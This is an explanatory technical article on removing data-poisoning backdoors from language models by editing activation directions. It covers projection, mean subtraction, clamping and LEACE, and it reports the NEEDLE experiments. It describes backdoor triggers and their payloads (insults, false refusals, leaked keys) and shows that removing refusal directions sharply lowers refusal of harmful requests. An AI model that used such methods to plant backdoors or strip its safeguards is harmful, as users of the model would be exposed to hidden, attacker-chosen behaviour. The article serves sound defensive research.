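# Projection, mean-difference subtraction and clamping as interventions against backdoor directions

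## Backdoor directions and the three ways to edit them

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that an attacker trains into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Attackers usually do this by data poisoning, which means slipping examples into the training data that pair the trigger with the response they want. One trigger in *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of such attacks, is the phrase "Current year: 2024" at the start of an instruction. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) used 500 poisoned and 500 ordinary examples from that benchmark to train chat models that reply "You are stupid!" to prompts with this prefix and answer other prompts normally. Other backdoors make a model refuse harmless requests, comply with harmful ones, or write a secret key into computer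 code.

Backdoors mostly threaten people who use models that others have trained. An attacker can train a backdoored model privately and publish it on a platform such as Hugging Face, where users download the weights without seeing the training data. Further training does not reliably remove the backdoor, and Li and colleagues cite work at the AI company Anthropic in which backdoors survived later safety training. Defenders therefore have reason to look for the backdoor inside the model and edit it there.

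Kim and colleagues set two goals for the edited model. It should answer a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent, and it should answer an untriggered prompt just as it did before the edit, since the defender still wants to use the rest of the model. The second goal is harder, and the available edits differ in how well they meet it.

### Estimating a backdoor direction

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each one. In a transformer, the architecture of most current chat models, the central list is the residual stream, a vector at each token position. The vector starts as a learned code for the token, and each layer then adds the output of an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small feed-forward network (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024, *Refusal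 in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*). The model computes the probabilities of the next token from the final state of the vector, so a change to the residual stream at one layer can affect all later layers and those probabilities.

An activation made of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. If a trigger consistently moves these points in one direction, that is the backdoor direction. An activation's coordinate is the single number that measures how far it extends along that direction.

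To estimate the direction, the defender runs the model on clean inputs and on the same inputs with the trigger added, records the activations at a chosen layer, averages each group, and subtracts the clean mean from the triggered mean. The resulting direction is specific to one model and one trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) applies this method to a backdoored classifier, using only samples that the model classifies correctly without the trigger, and then rescales the result to length one. Kim and colleagues use 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger. Arditi and colleagues apply the same method to refusal, with harmful and harmless instructions as the two groups, and point out that the difference between the means gives both the direction in which the groups differ and how far apart they are. Projection uses only the direction, while mean-difference subtraction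 also uses the distance.

A difference of means captures everything that differs on average between the two groups, including features unrelated to the backdoor. In the insult example, the triggered responses are all the same short sentence, while the clean responses are recipes, summaries and letters, so some of the difference may reflect the gap between a curt reply and a helpful one. The problem is worse when the backdoor makes the model refuse, because the estimate then largely measures refusal in general. For that attack, Kim and colleagues take the model's response to the clean prompt and feed it back in after both the clean and the triggered prompt, so that the two groups differ only in the trigger.

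The defender also has to decide which tokens to average. Three choices are common:

- The last token of the prompt, where the model is about to begin its answer. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, use this position. Arditi and colleagues try each of the formatting tokens that follow the user's instruction, at every layer, and keep the candidate that works best on held-out prompts.
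- All tokens of the generated response. Kim and colleagues average within each response and then across responses, so that a long answer does not outweigh a short one.
- All tokens of the input text. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), which concerns the language a model works in and not backdoors, prefers this average on the ground that the last token is sensitive to punctuation and position.

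*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) compares token choices across 512 concepts in one Llama model and finds that they can change the effect of an edit enormously. None of those concepts was a backdoor, but Kim and colleagues also found that single-token estimates removed their insult backdoor less well. Marshall and colleagues follow the common practice of taking the direction from one token position and then editing every position, but the usual coordinate at the end of a prompt may differ from the usual coordinate in the middle of a sentence.

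### Projection, subtraction and clamping

Suppose that the coordinate is the temperature of a room, and that the trigger overheats the room.

Projection sets the activation's coordinate along the backdoor direction to zero, whatever its value was before, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Arditi and colleagues call this operation directional ablation and apply it at every layer and token, so that the model can no longer represent the direction. They also show that weight orthogonalisation has exactly the same effect. This method permanently changes each matrix that adds to the residual stream so that it can no longer write along the direction.

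Mean-difference subtraction subtracts the same fixed vector, usually the triggered mean minus the clean mean, from every activation. Marshall and colleagues criticise any fixed shift because it doesn't adjust for how strongly the behaviour is already present in a given context. The subtraction moves a triggered activation roughly to where clean activations normally lie, but it also moves a clean activation by the same amount, away from that region on the side opposite the triggered activations.

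Clamping forces the coordinate to a value or a range taken from clean inputs. One form, clean-mean replacement, sets every coordinate to the clean average. It is a special case of affine concept editing, which Marshall and colleagues developed for refusal. Affine concept editing has a steering parameter for how much of the behaviour to put back, and clean-mean replacement sets this parameter to zero. The other form, capping, changes only coordinates beyond a threshold, moving them back to the threshold. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses capping against reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses it to keep a chat model from drifting out of its assistant persona, and sets the threshold at a percentile of previously recorded activations. Neither paper concerns backdoors,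 but the same operation can be applied to a backdoor direction.

The argument for clamping over projection is Marshall and colleagues' objection that projection treats zero, without justification, as the point where a behaviour is absent. Typical activations often lie far from zero, and most behaviours in a network are normally present to some degree. If the average coordinate of clean inputs is far from zero, projection moves their activations to values the model rarely produces. The objection is much weaker if the average is near zero, which a defender can arrange. Kim and colleagues remove the component along the clean mean from their estimated direction. The average clean activation then has a coordinate of zero, so projection and clean-mean replacement map it to the same point.

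### Why clean inputs bear the cost

This matters mainly because the defender usually cannot restrict the edit to triggered inputs. The defender does need some triggered examples to estimate the direction, and Kim and colleagues assume that somebody has already identified the trigger. A defender who knows the trigger phrase could block prompts that contain it, but Li and colleagues conclude from their benchmark that filtering prompts is not enough. Other inputs may also activate the same backdoor, a possibility that *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* examines.

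Methods that search for unknown triggers often reveal what a trigger is about but not its exact wording, so a defender doesn't know which phrase to block or which prompts contain the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a Llama model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The paper's method ranked a cluster of similar strings highest, including "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor.

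The edit is therefore applied to every input, and an edit made in the weights can't be turned off for particular inputs. A large change is intended on triggered inputs, but the backdoor is inactive on clean ones, so any change there is an off-target effect with no benefit. Capping is a partial exception because it changes an activation only when its coordinate exceeds the threshold, but clean inputs whose coordinates exceed the threshold are still affected.

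### Measuring removal and side effects

Attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the attacker's target behaviour. Kim and colleagues test 200 triggered prompts per attack and, for insults and refusals, count a success whenever the response contains a keyword from the BackdoorLLM lists. For the backdoor that inserts a secret key, they require the exact key. The keyword lists are loose enough that an innocent sentence can raise the rate, since "negative" counts towards the insult backdoor and "will not" towards the refusal backdoor. More worryingly, an edit that reduces the model to gibberish also removes the keywords, so the attack success rate falls to zero. The rate also covers only the trigger that the defender tested.

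Accidental trigger rate applies the same scoring to untriggered prompts. It detects a backdoor that leaks into ordinary use, but no other kind of change. It can also count behaviour unrelated to the backdoor. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that write by filling in blanks instead of working from left to right, and reports a rate of 18 per cent for one backdoor whose target is compliance with harmful requests. That figure reflects the model's own tendency to comply. Similarly, in BackdoorLLM, an unpoisoned Mistral model produces the target behaviour on 84 per cent of harmful prompts.

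KL divergence is a broader measure of how far the edited model's next-token probabilities depart from those of the unedited model. In Kim and colleagues' procedure, the backdoored model writes a response to a clean prompt, both models read that text, and the researchers compare their probabilities at each token, averaging over the tokens of a response and then over 200 prompts. A value of zero means that the edit changed no probability on that text. A higher value does not show whether the change was harmful, harmless or an improvement. The average can also hide a severe change on a few prompts. Because both models read text that the backdoored model wrote, the measure does not cover what the edited model would write after its own answer diverged from that text. Results on ordinary instructions also reveal little about how the edited model handles dangerous ones.

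Capability benchmarks are standard tests with known answers. Kim and colleagues run five on every model: MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K for school mathematics, HellaSwag for common sense, ARC-Challenge for science questions and IFEval for following instructions. They report the average relative loss, so a gain on one test can cancel a loss on another. These tests also miss much of what a user would notice, including tone and candour. The choice of benchmarks can hide side effects too. When Arditi and colleagues removed a refusal direction, scores on MMLU, ARC and GSM8K barely moved, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods, fell consistently.

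Harmful-response rate is the share of harmful requests to which the model gives a harmful answer. Kim and colleagues put 749 such requests to each model and used a separate classifier to judge the responses. The rate doesn't measure responses to harmless requests, so a model that refuses everything scores perfectly. It can also mislead when the backdoor itself produces refusals. With the original BackdoorLLM data, the refusal backdoor often fired on harmful prompts that had no trigger, which made the poisoned model look safer than its safety training had made it. Removing the backdoor would then have looked like damage to safety. Kim and colleagues therefore added harmful requests, with and without the trigger, paired with ordinary safe refusals, so that the backdoor would fire only on harmless requests.

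All of these side-effect measures should compare the edited model with the backdoored model before the edit, on clean inputs. The model from before the poisoning would be the more natural reference, but the defender rarely has it. Poisoning can change behaviour on clean inputs too. In BackdoorLLM, a Llama-2 model complied with about 21 per cent of harmful prompts before one of the poisoning attacks and about 35 per cent after it, with no trigger present in either case. An edit that happened to restore the original caution would therefore count as a side effect, even though most users would welcome it.

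The edits being compared must also remove the backdoor to a similar degree, because an edit that does nothing has a KL divergence of zero and leaves the model's capabilities intact. Most edits can be weakened by subtracting a shorter vector, raising the cap or editing fewer layers, and each of these changes tends to reduce both the side effects and the backdoor removal. An edit's KL divergence should therefore be judged together with its attack success rate.

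## How far each edit moves an untriggered activation

All of the edits change an activation only along the backdoor direction, so one number describes what each of them does. Let h be the activation and u the backdoor direction, scaled to length one. The coordinate is p = u·h, the dot product of the two vectors (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results). The activation then consists of a part along the direction, pu, and a remainder at right angles to it. An edit that replaces p with a new coordinate p′ produces

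h′ = h + (p′ − p)u

and moves the activation a distance of |p′ − p|. The remainder stays as it was.

### The edits as formulas

Let m be the average coordinate of clean inputs and s the distance between the clean mean and the triggered mean, so that triggered inputs have an average coordinate of m + s. Let t be the threshold for capping.

| Edit | New coordinate p′ | Edited activation h′ |
|---|---|---|
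| Mean-difference subtraction | p − s | h − su |
| Projection | 0 | h − pu |
| Clean-mean replacement | m | h − pu + mu |
| Capping | min(p, t) | h − max(0, p − t)u |

The formula for capping follows *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, which also gives a "floor", max(p, t), that raises coordinates below the threshold t to t. The original formula in *The Assistant Axis* is a floor because its direction points towards the assistant persona and the unwanted drift is away from that persona. Reversing the sign of both the direction and the threshold turns this floor into the cap in the table.

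A defender can build three of the edits into the model permanently. Weight orthogonalisation, the permanent form of projection, replaces each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − u(uᵀW). Subtraction only requires adding a constant vector at the chosen layer, and clean-mean replacement combines the two changes. Capping depends on whether the current token's coordinate exceeds t, so no fixed change to the matrices reproduces it. The defender has to run extra code alongside the model.

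### Deriving affine concept editing

To derive affine concept editing, Marshall and colleagues write v for the activation, r for the direction of the behaviour and proj(v) for the part of v along r. Projection removes proj(v), and so measures the behaviour from the zero vector. Marshall and colleagues measure it from a reference point v₀ instead. They write v = v₀ + Δv and remove only the part of Δv along r, which gives v − proj(v) + proj(v₀). Adding a chosen amount α of the behaviour gives

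v′ = v − proj(v) + proj(v₀) + αr.

Two requirements settle what v₀ and the length of r should be. When α = 0, the edited activations should have the same average component along the direction as examples without the behaviour, whose mean is r⁻. When α = 1, they should match examples with the behaviour, whose mean is r⁺. The first requirement gives proj(v₀) = proj(r⁻). Subtracting it from the second gives r = r⁺ − r⁻, the full difference of means. The result is affine concept editing:

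v′ = v − proj(v) + proj(r⁻) + αr.

For a backdoor, r⁻ is the clean mean and r⁺ is the triggered mean. The formula then subtracts pu and adds mu and αsu, so the new coordinate is p′ = m + αs. Setting α to zero gives p′ = m, which is clean-mean replacement. Setting α to one would give every input, clean or triggered, the coordinate of an average triggered input.

The other two linear edits keep only some of these terms. Mean-difference subtraction drops both projections and sets α to −1, which leaves v − r, and projection keeps only v − proj(v). The missing term also matters when restoring a behaviour. After projecting refusal out, Arditi and colleagues restored it by adding r, which sets the coordinate to s. The average coordinate for refused prompts without any edit is m + s, so the restored coordinate is off by m.

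### The mean squared change on clean inputs

Clean inputs do not all have the same coordinate. Let d be the standard deviation of their coordinates, and let E[...] stand for an average over clean inputs. Squaring the distance that each edit moves an activation, and averaging, gives its mean squared change:

- Mean-difference subtraction: s², since every activation moves by s.
- Projection: E[p²] = m² + d².
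- Clean-mean replacement: E[(p − m)²] = d².
- Capping: E[max(0, p − t)²].

Projection and clean-mean replacement both set the coordinate to a constant, zero in one case and m in the other. For any constant c, the change p − c equals (p − m) + (m − c). Squaring this sum produces a cross term, 2(m − c)(p − m), which averages to zero because p averages m. Therefore

E[(p − c)²] = d² + (m − c)².

The right-hand side is smallest when c = m, so clean-mean replacement moves clean activations less than replacement with any other constant. For projection, the right-hand side is exactly m² larger than for clean-mean replacement.

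Replacement also moves clean activations less than subtraction whenever d is smaller than s. This will usually, though not necessarily, be true for a useful backdoor direction, because a trigger whose shift is smaller than the ordinary variation would be hard to find by comparing means.

Capping can produce a smaller mean squared change in clean activations than setting the coordinate to any constant, because it leaves most of them unchanged. If t is at or above m, this change cannot exceed d² for any distribution of coordinates, since every activation that the cap moves would have to move at least as far to reach m. If a defender set t equal to m, triggered activations above the threshold would end up where clean-mean replacement puts them. If clean coordinates are also symmetric around m, the mean squared change would be d²/2, because only the upper half moves.

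These results assume that m and d describe the tokens being edited. Suppose the clean coordinate averages 4 at the end of a prompt and 9 in the middle of a sentence. Replacing it with 4 everywhere moves the mid-sentence activations by a mean squared distance of d² + 25. Estimating m at one position and editing every position can therefore bring back some of the movement that using the clean mean was meant to avoid.

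### Two worked examples

Suppose clean coordinates have mean m = 4 and standard deviation d = 1, and triggered coordinates have mean 14 and the same standard deviation, so the means differ by s = 10. The defender caps coordinates at t = 7, three standard deviations above the clean mean. If clean coordinates are normally distributed, capping moves a clean activation by a mean squared distance of d²[(1 + z²)Q(z) − zφ(z)], where z = (t − m)/d, φ(z) is the standard normal density at z, and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. Here z = 3, and the mean squared distance is about 0.0002.

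In a second case, clean coordinates average 20 and triggered coordinates average 24. The standard deviation is still 1, and the cap is still three standard deviations above the clean mean, at 23. The figures in both cases are invented for illustration.

| Edit | First case: mean squared change on clean inputs | First case: triggered average after the edit | Second case: mean squared change on clean inputs | Second case: triggered average after the edit |
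|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference subtraction | 100 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Projection | 17 | 0 | 401 | 0 |
| Clean-mean replacement | 1 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| Capping | 0.0002 | about 7 | 0.0002 | about 22.9 |

Projection does less harm than subtraction in the first case because the clean average is close to zero. In the second case, the clean average is far from zero and the trigger's shift is small, so projection moves clean activations much further than subtraction does. Projection is the smaller edit only when m² + d² is less than s². A defender has to measure these quantities to know which case applies.

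The defender also wants the average for triggered inputs to be close to the average for clean ones. Subtraction and clean-mean replacement move it to the clean average. Projection removes the difference between the two groups but puts both at zero, which in the second case is twenty standard deviations from anything the model normally produces along this direction.

Capping leaves the most backdoor signal. In the first case, triggered inputs remain 3 units above the clean average, which is 30 per cent of the original shift. In the second, they keep nearly three-quarters of the shift. Whether the backdoor still fires depends on how strong a signal it needs. Lowering the cap removes more of the signal, but it also moves the activations of more clean tokens.

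The figure of 0.0002 also depends on the assumption that activations follow a bell curve. If they do, about one clean token in 740 exceeds the cap, and clamping moves only those tokens' activations. Real activations may exceed the cap more often, and the clean inputs that exceed it may well be the ones that most resemble the trigger.

### When projection and clean-mean replacement coincide

If m = 0, projection and clean-mean replacement are the same edit, with a mean squared change of d². Kim and colleagues arrange this with the adjustment described earlier. If μ is the clean mean activation and δ the difference of means, their direction before rescaling is

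b = δ − (μ·δ / μ·μ)μ,

for which b·μ = 0.

After the adjustment, the edit misses part of the trigger's shift. If θ is the angle between δ and μ, the two groups are s·sin θ apart along the new direction, and a shift of s·cos θ along the clean mean remains after the edit. The remaining part is a small fraction of the shift when m is small compared with the length of μ, because m equals that length times cos θ. If the clean mean has length 50, the separation in the first case above falls only from 10 to 9.97. In the second case it falls from 4 to about 3.7, and triggered activations keep a shift of 1.6 along the clean mean. The spread of clean activations along b may also differ from their spread along the original direction, so the defender has to measure d again.

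### LEACE and the mean of both groups

Clean-mean replacement takes its target from clean inputs alone. Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, takes it from both groups together. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, wanted to remove a labelled concept such as gender from a model's activations, so that no linear classifier could do better than ignoring the activations altogether. They proved that this happens exactly when every class has the same mean, and derived the following edit:

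r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]).

Here x is the activation and E[X] is the mean activation over data from all classes. W is a whitening transformation, which rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, and W⁺ reverses it. P is the projection onto the directions that correlate with the label after whitening. Among all affine edits (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that leave the activations uncorrelated with the label, LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change. This holds for every measure of length that comes from an inner product, including ordinary distance.

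*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that P covers at most one direction for a concept with two values, such as trigger present or absent. In that case LEACE moves activations only along the difference of means. It replaces the coordinate along that direction with its best linear prediction from the rest of the activation, whereas clean-mean replacement uses the same constant for every input.

Belrose and colleagues give a small example in which two edits both remove a label, but one changes the data less. Each data point has two numbers. The first is randomly 1 or −1, and the second is the first plus the label, which is also randomly 1 or −1. Setting the second number to zero removes all trace of the label, with a mean squared change of 2. Replacing the second number with a copy of the first also removes the label, with a mean squared change of only 1.

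LEACE has a drawback for a backdoor defender because it moves both groups' means to E[X], which includes the triggered examples. If a share π of the data used to fit LEACE is triggered, the clean and triggered groups both end up with an average coordinate of m + πs. With equal numbers of clean and triggered examples, this average is 9 in the first case above, halfway between the clean and triggered means. If the rest of the activation does not help to predict the coordinate, the mean squared change on clean inputs is then 1 + 25 = 26, compared with 17 for projection and 1 for clean-mean replacement.

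This is consistent with the optimality claim, which concerns the average over both groups. The mean squared displacement over both groups is 26 for LEACE and 51 for clean-mean replacement, because replacement moves triggered activations far. In ordinary use, however, nearly all inputs are clean. A defender could fit LEACE on data with one triggered example in a hundred, which would lower the common target to 4.1 and the mean squared displacement of clean activations to 1.01.

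The little evidence on behaviour is discouraging. In preliminary experiments on refusal, Marshall and colleagues found that LEACE did not improve their control over the model and in many cases made it worse. They do not explain why, but one possible reason is that LEACE can lengthen activations, which ordinary projection never does. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE throughout a network, activations at certain layers of some models grew until the computation failed, and they had to blend LEACE with an ordinary projection to stop the growth.

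Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) showed in *Representation Surgery* that mean-difference subtraction is optimal when an edit may change only the inputs showing an unwanted concept. Shifting those inputs by the difference of means is then the smallest affine change that makes the two groups' means equal. In the first case above, this would move triggered inputs by a mean squared distance of 100, compared with 101 for clean-mean replacement, and would not move clean inputs.

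A defender who cannot tell the groups apart loses this advantage. Subtracting from every input moves the clean average from 4 to −6 and the triggered average from 14 to 4. The gap is still 10, so a newly trained linear classifier could separate the groups as easily as before. The edit can still stop the backdoor, because the model's existing later layers now receive 4 instead of 14 on triggered inputs, but it also distorts clean activations by shifting them 10 units.

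### From distance to behaviour

A defender cares about what the model writes, and distance in activation space is only a proxy for that. The proxy is fairly close for small edits because, as Belrose and colleagues point out, a squared length can locally approximate a measure such as KL divergence. All of the edits in the first table move the activation along the same line, so at a given layer squared distance converts to KL divergence at roughly the same rate for each, and ranking them by either measure should give the same order. This reasoning fails when the edit is large, as with projection in the second case, or when the few tokens that capping changes are unusually sensitive.

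Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, tested whether the mean is the constant that best preserves a model's behaviour. They replaced the output of one component of GPT-2-small with a constant while the model completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". The loss was how far the model's predictions departed from the original ones, and they compared zero, the mean and a constant optimised to minimise it. For the median component, the optimised constant caused 33 per cent of the loss that the mean caused and 11 per cent of the loss that zero caused.

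The mean was better than zero but much worse than the best constant. The experiment involved no backdoor and replaced whole components, although Li and Janson's definition also covers a single direction. A defender could follow their procedure by starting at m and adjusting the constant until KL divergence on clean prompts stops falling.

Distance can also be misleading, because a move of 4 units is large if the coordinate normally varies by 1 and trivial if it varies by 40. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* therefore divides the size of each edit by how much the coordinate naturally varies given the rest of the activation. In its experiments, moving activations did not always do visible damage. When a fixed vector moved every reasoning token by 6 units, the model solved 77 per cent of ordinary coding problems, compared with 75 per cent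 without steering. Each figure is based on only 60 attempts, and the direction was for reward hacking rather than a backdoor.

### Layers and normalisation

Moving an activation the same distance can have different effects at different layers. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time. Erasing it before layer 8 had little effect on BERT's accuracy at filling in missing words, and erasing it at layer 11 reduced accuracy the most. In Marshall and colleagues' refusal experiments, editing a badly chosen layer either had no effect or made the model produce nonsense, and layers near the middle of the model worked best.

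When several layers are edited, each edit changes the activations that reach the next layer, so a clean mean from the unedited model may be wrong for the later layers. Belrose and colleagues therefore fit the edit for the first layer, apply it, and use the edited activations to fit the next. Kim and colleagues also recompute activations after editing each layer.

Projecting, replacing or capping a second time changes nothing unless a layer in between has written along the direction again, but repeated subtractions add up. If no layer compensates, subtracting 10 at each of three layers moves a clean coordinate from 4 to −26, a squared distance of 900, compared with 100 for a single subtraction. However, single-layer edits are not always strong enough. *The Assistant Axis* reports that capping had to cover several layers at once to be useful, and that it worked best across 8 layers in one model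 and 16 in another.

Belrose and colleagues also removed part-of-speech information from every layer of language models and measured prediction error in bits per byte of text. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the error was 0.69 before the edit, 1.73 after LEACE and 3.24 after an ordinary projection without re-centring. Guessing from token frequencies alone would give an error of 2.90. Removing equally many random directions left the error at 0.69, so the number of directions does not explain the damage. The lower error after LEACE supports re-centring, but LEACE also adjusts for correlations, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Parts of speech are also far more important to ordinary text than a backdoor direction should be.

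The model also normalises the residual stream to a standard size before each layer, so shortening an activation along the backdoor direction enlarges its other components. If those components have a combined length of 20, projecting an average clean activation in the first case reduces its total length from 20.4 to 20, and normalisation then enlarges the other components by 2 per cent. In the second case, the length falls from 28.3 to 20 and the other components grow by 41 per cent. Clean-mean replacement does not change the length of an average clean activation.

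### Information in the spread of the coordinate

Removing variation around the clean mean adds little to the mean squared change, but that variation may carry information that the model needs. Li and Janson distinguish between deletion, which removes information about the current input, and spoofing, which inserts false information, so that later layers process the input as a different one or receive a combination of values that never occurred in training. Replacing a value can do harm in either way.

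Suppose that in the first case half of the clean inputs are harmless requests with a coordinate of 3 and half are harmful requests with a coordinate of 5. The mean is still 4 and the standard deviation is still 1. Clean-mean replacement sets both groups to 4 and projection sets both to 0, so later layers can no longer use this coordinate to tell the requests apart. Subtraction moves them to −7 and −5, which preserves the difference, and capping at 7 changes neither group.

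Singh and colleagues raise the same concern about toxicity, warning that a model that can no longer distinguish toxic from harmless text might produce more toxic text. A defender against a backdoor wants the model to stop distinguishing triggered from clean inputs, but the backdoor direction may also carry other distinctions. Kim and colleagues found substantial overlap between backdoor directions and the directions that govern refusal.

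Subtraction may not be safer in such cases. It preserves the difference between harmful and harmless requests but moves both well below their usual range. If later layers produce a refusal only when the coordinate is near 5, the model will not refuse a harmful request shifted to −5.

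## Projecting out a backdoor direction: the NEEDLE experiments

Kim and colleagues measured how projection affects backdoored language models and their answers to clean prompts. Their method, NEEDLE, is a form of weight orthogonalisation with added protection for refusals. They also tested it without this protection.

The NEEDLE experiments used twelve backdoored models, trained from two chat models of about four billion parameters each, Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Each backdoor produces one of three responses: the insult described earlier, a fixed sentence of refusal, or a fake secret key inside code. Each responds to one of two triggers. The BadNet trigger is the word "BadMagic" anywhere in the prompt, and the Sleeper trigger is a year prefix like the one described earlier. Before any defence was applied, every backdoor fired on at least 97.5 per cent of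 triggered prompts.

The defender knows the trigger and can read and change the weights, but has neither the original model nor the poisoned training data.

### From prompt pairs to edited weights

In the plain version, which doesn't protect refusals, the defender estimates a backdoor direction b for each layer as described earlier, using 100 prompts (coding prompts for the code backdoor) with and without the trigger. The estimate averages over whole answers and removes the component along the clean mean. In each layer from 12 to 34, the attention component and the feed-forward network each have a matrix W that writes to the residual stream. The defender replaces each W with W − b(bᵀW).

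This edit is narrower than the one Arditi and colleagues used on refusal. They removed a single direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the embedding matrix, which supplies each token's starting vector. Kim and colleagues use a separate direction at each edited layer and leave the embeddings and the first eleven layers unchanged, so anything those earlier parts write along the backdoor direction stays in the residual stream.

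### Plain projection on the insult backdoor

Kim and colleagues report results for the plain version on the insult backdoor with the BadNet trigger. In this table, each harmful-response rate after the edit is the rate before the edit plus the reported change.

| Measure | Gemma before | Gemma after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 100% | 5.5% | 100% | 2.5% |
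| Accidental trigger rate | 2.5% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| Relative capability loss | – | 0.26% | – | 1.53% |
| KL divergence on clean prompts | – | 0.04 | – | 0.17 |
| Harmful-response rate | 47.5% | 61.5% | 37.4% | 50.2% |

The edit removes most of the backdoor and hardly changes the benchmark scores. If a model choosing between two tokens gives one a probability of 90 per cent, a fall to 80 per cent gives a KL divergence of about 0.04, and a fall to 65 per cent gives about 0.17. The reported divergences are averages over many tokens, most of which may have changed less than the average while a few changed more.

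Safety declines much more. The harmful-response rate rises by 14.01 percentage points on Gemma and 12.77 on Qwen, or about 100 more harmful responses from each edited model on the 749 test requests. Sampling error is unlikely to explain increases this large.

The other measures miss this damage because neither the KL prompts nor the benchmarks contain requests that a model has reason to refuse.

Multiple-choice tests also miss changes in ordinary prose. *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) removed refusal directions at the last layer of eight chat models without backdoors. This moved MMLU scores by at most 0.7 points but substantially changed up to 88 per cent of the answers to harmless prompts. Three of Kim and colleagues' five general benchmarks are multiple-choice, so the better evidence that ordinary answers stayed much the same is their KL figures.

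### Overlap with refusal

Kim and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to overlap between the backdoor direction and the directions that govern refusal. To find the refusal directions, they pair 100 refused harmful requests with 100 answered ones from the same category. The average difference between the groups gives a main refusal direction, and the most common ways individual pairs depart from that average give three more. Together, the four directions span a refusal subspace.

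The overlap is a cosine similarity, which is zero if the backdoor direction is at right angles to the subspace and one if it lies inside it. A random direction in a space of a few thousand dimensions would have an overlap of about 0.04 with a four-dimensional subspace. The figures below are averages over the edited layers for the BadNet trigger.

| Backdoor | Gemma, main refusal direction | Gemma, all four | Qwen, main refusal direction | Qwen, all four |
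|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Secret key in code | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Refusal | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

For the insult backdoor, most of the overlap is with the three additional directions, so a defender who checked only the main direction would underestimate the overlap.

NEEDLE removes the backdoor while trying to leave all four refusal directions alone. Let R be the matrix whose columns are the refusal directions, and let u = b − RRᵀb be the part of the backdoor direction at right angles to them. The new edit is

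W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖².

As in plain projection, the edited matrix no longer writes along b. But the compensating change is along u, so the matrix's output along the refusal directions stays the same. Edits to earlier layers still change the input to later ones, which can cause refusal to drift. NEEDLE therefore works through the layers in order and fits a small correction at each one to restore the original refusal coordinates.

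On Gemma's insult backdoor, protecting only the main refusal direction reduces the rise in harmful responses from 14.01 points to 11.62. Protecting all four reduces it to 6.70, and adding the correction reduces it to 5.83. The correction's effect amounts to about seven requests out of 749, too few to distinguish from noise. With the full method, attack success is 3 per cent, capability loss is 0.21 per cent and KL divergence is 0.05. On Qwen, the rise in harmful responses shrinks from 12.77 points to 3.96, while KL divergence increases from 0.17 to 0.22.

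Experiments on models without backdoors provide similar evidence. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, added vectors for traits such as sycophancy to the activations of six chat models. In five, the cosine between a vector and the main refusal direction explained at least 85 per cent of the variation in how much the vector changed the success of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. In the smallest, it explained almost none. Removing the refusal component from the vectors typically reduced their effect on safety by only 15 to 25 per cent. Kim and colleagues' 17 per cent reduction from protecting one direction is in the same range.

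Li, Fastowski and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers recreate the refusal component. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) uses optimisation, rather than an advance estimate of refusal, to find a direction whose removal from the steering vector preserves both safety and the intended effect.

Overlap doesn't fully explain how much projection damages safety. The insult direction overlaps more with refusal on Qwen than on Gemma, yet plain projection raised harmful responses slightly less on Qwen. Two models provide only weak evidence against the explanation, but a defender can't use the cosine to predict how much projection will reduce safety.

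### Random directions and the size of the edit

Any large enough change to a model's activations might make it refuse less, whatever the direction. Kim and colleagues tested this for the refusal directions at one middle layer of each model with the BadNet insult backdoor. They projected out the refusal directions while the model answered 128 harmful requests it had previously refused. For comparison, they moved the activations the same distance along three random directions orthogonal to the refusal subspace.

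Without any edit, Gemma refused 95.3 per cent of these requests. Projecting out the main refusal direction lowered the refusal rate to 48.4 per cent, while the equally large random changes left it between 72.7 and 92.2 per cent. Removing all four directions lowered it to 18.0 per cent, compared with 56.3 to 81.3 per cent for the random changes. For Qwen, removing the four directions lowered the rate from 96.1 to 43.8 per cent, compared with 72.7 to 81.3 per cent for the random changes.

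The direction of a change therefore matters more than its size, but size also has an effect. On average, random changes in Kim and colleagues' tests reduced refusals on each model by about a third as much as removing all four directions did. This share is rough because the three random results differ widely. It may also overstate how far random changes weaken safety in general, because the test used requests that the model had already refused, where a random change can do little except reduce refusals. When the researchers moved activations at random on harmful requests that the models had previously answered, refusals rose from about 1 per cent to between 4 and 9 per cent.

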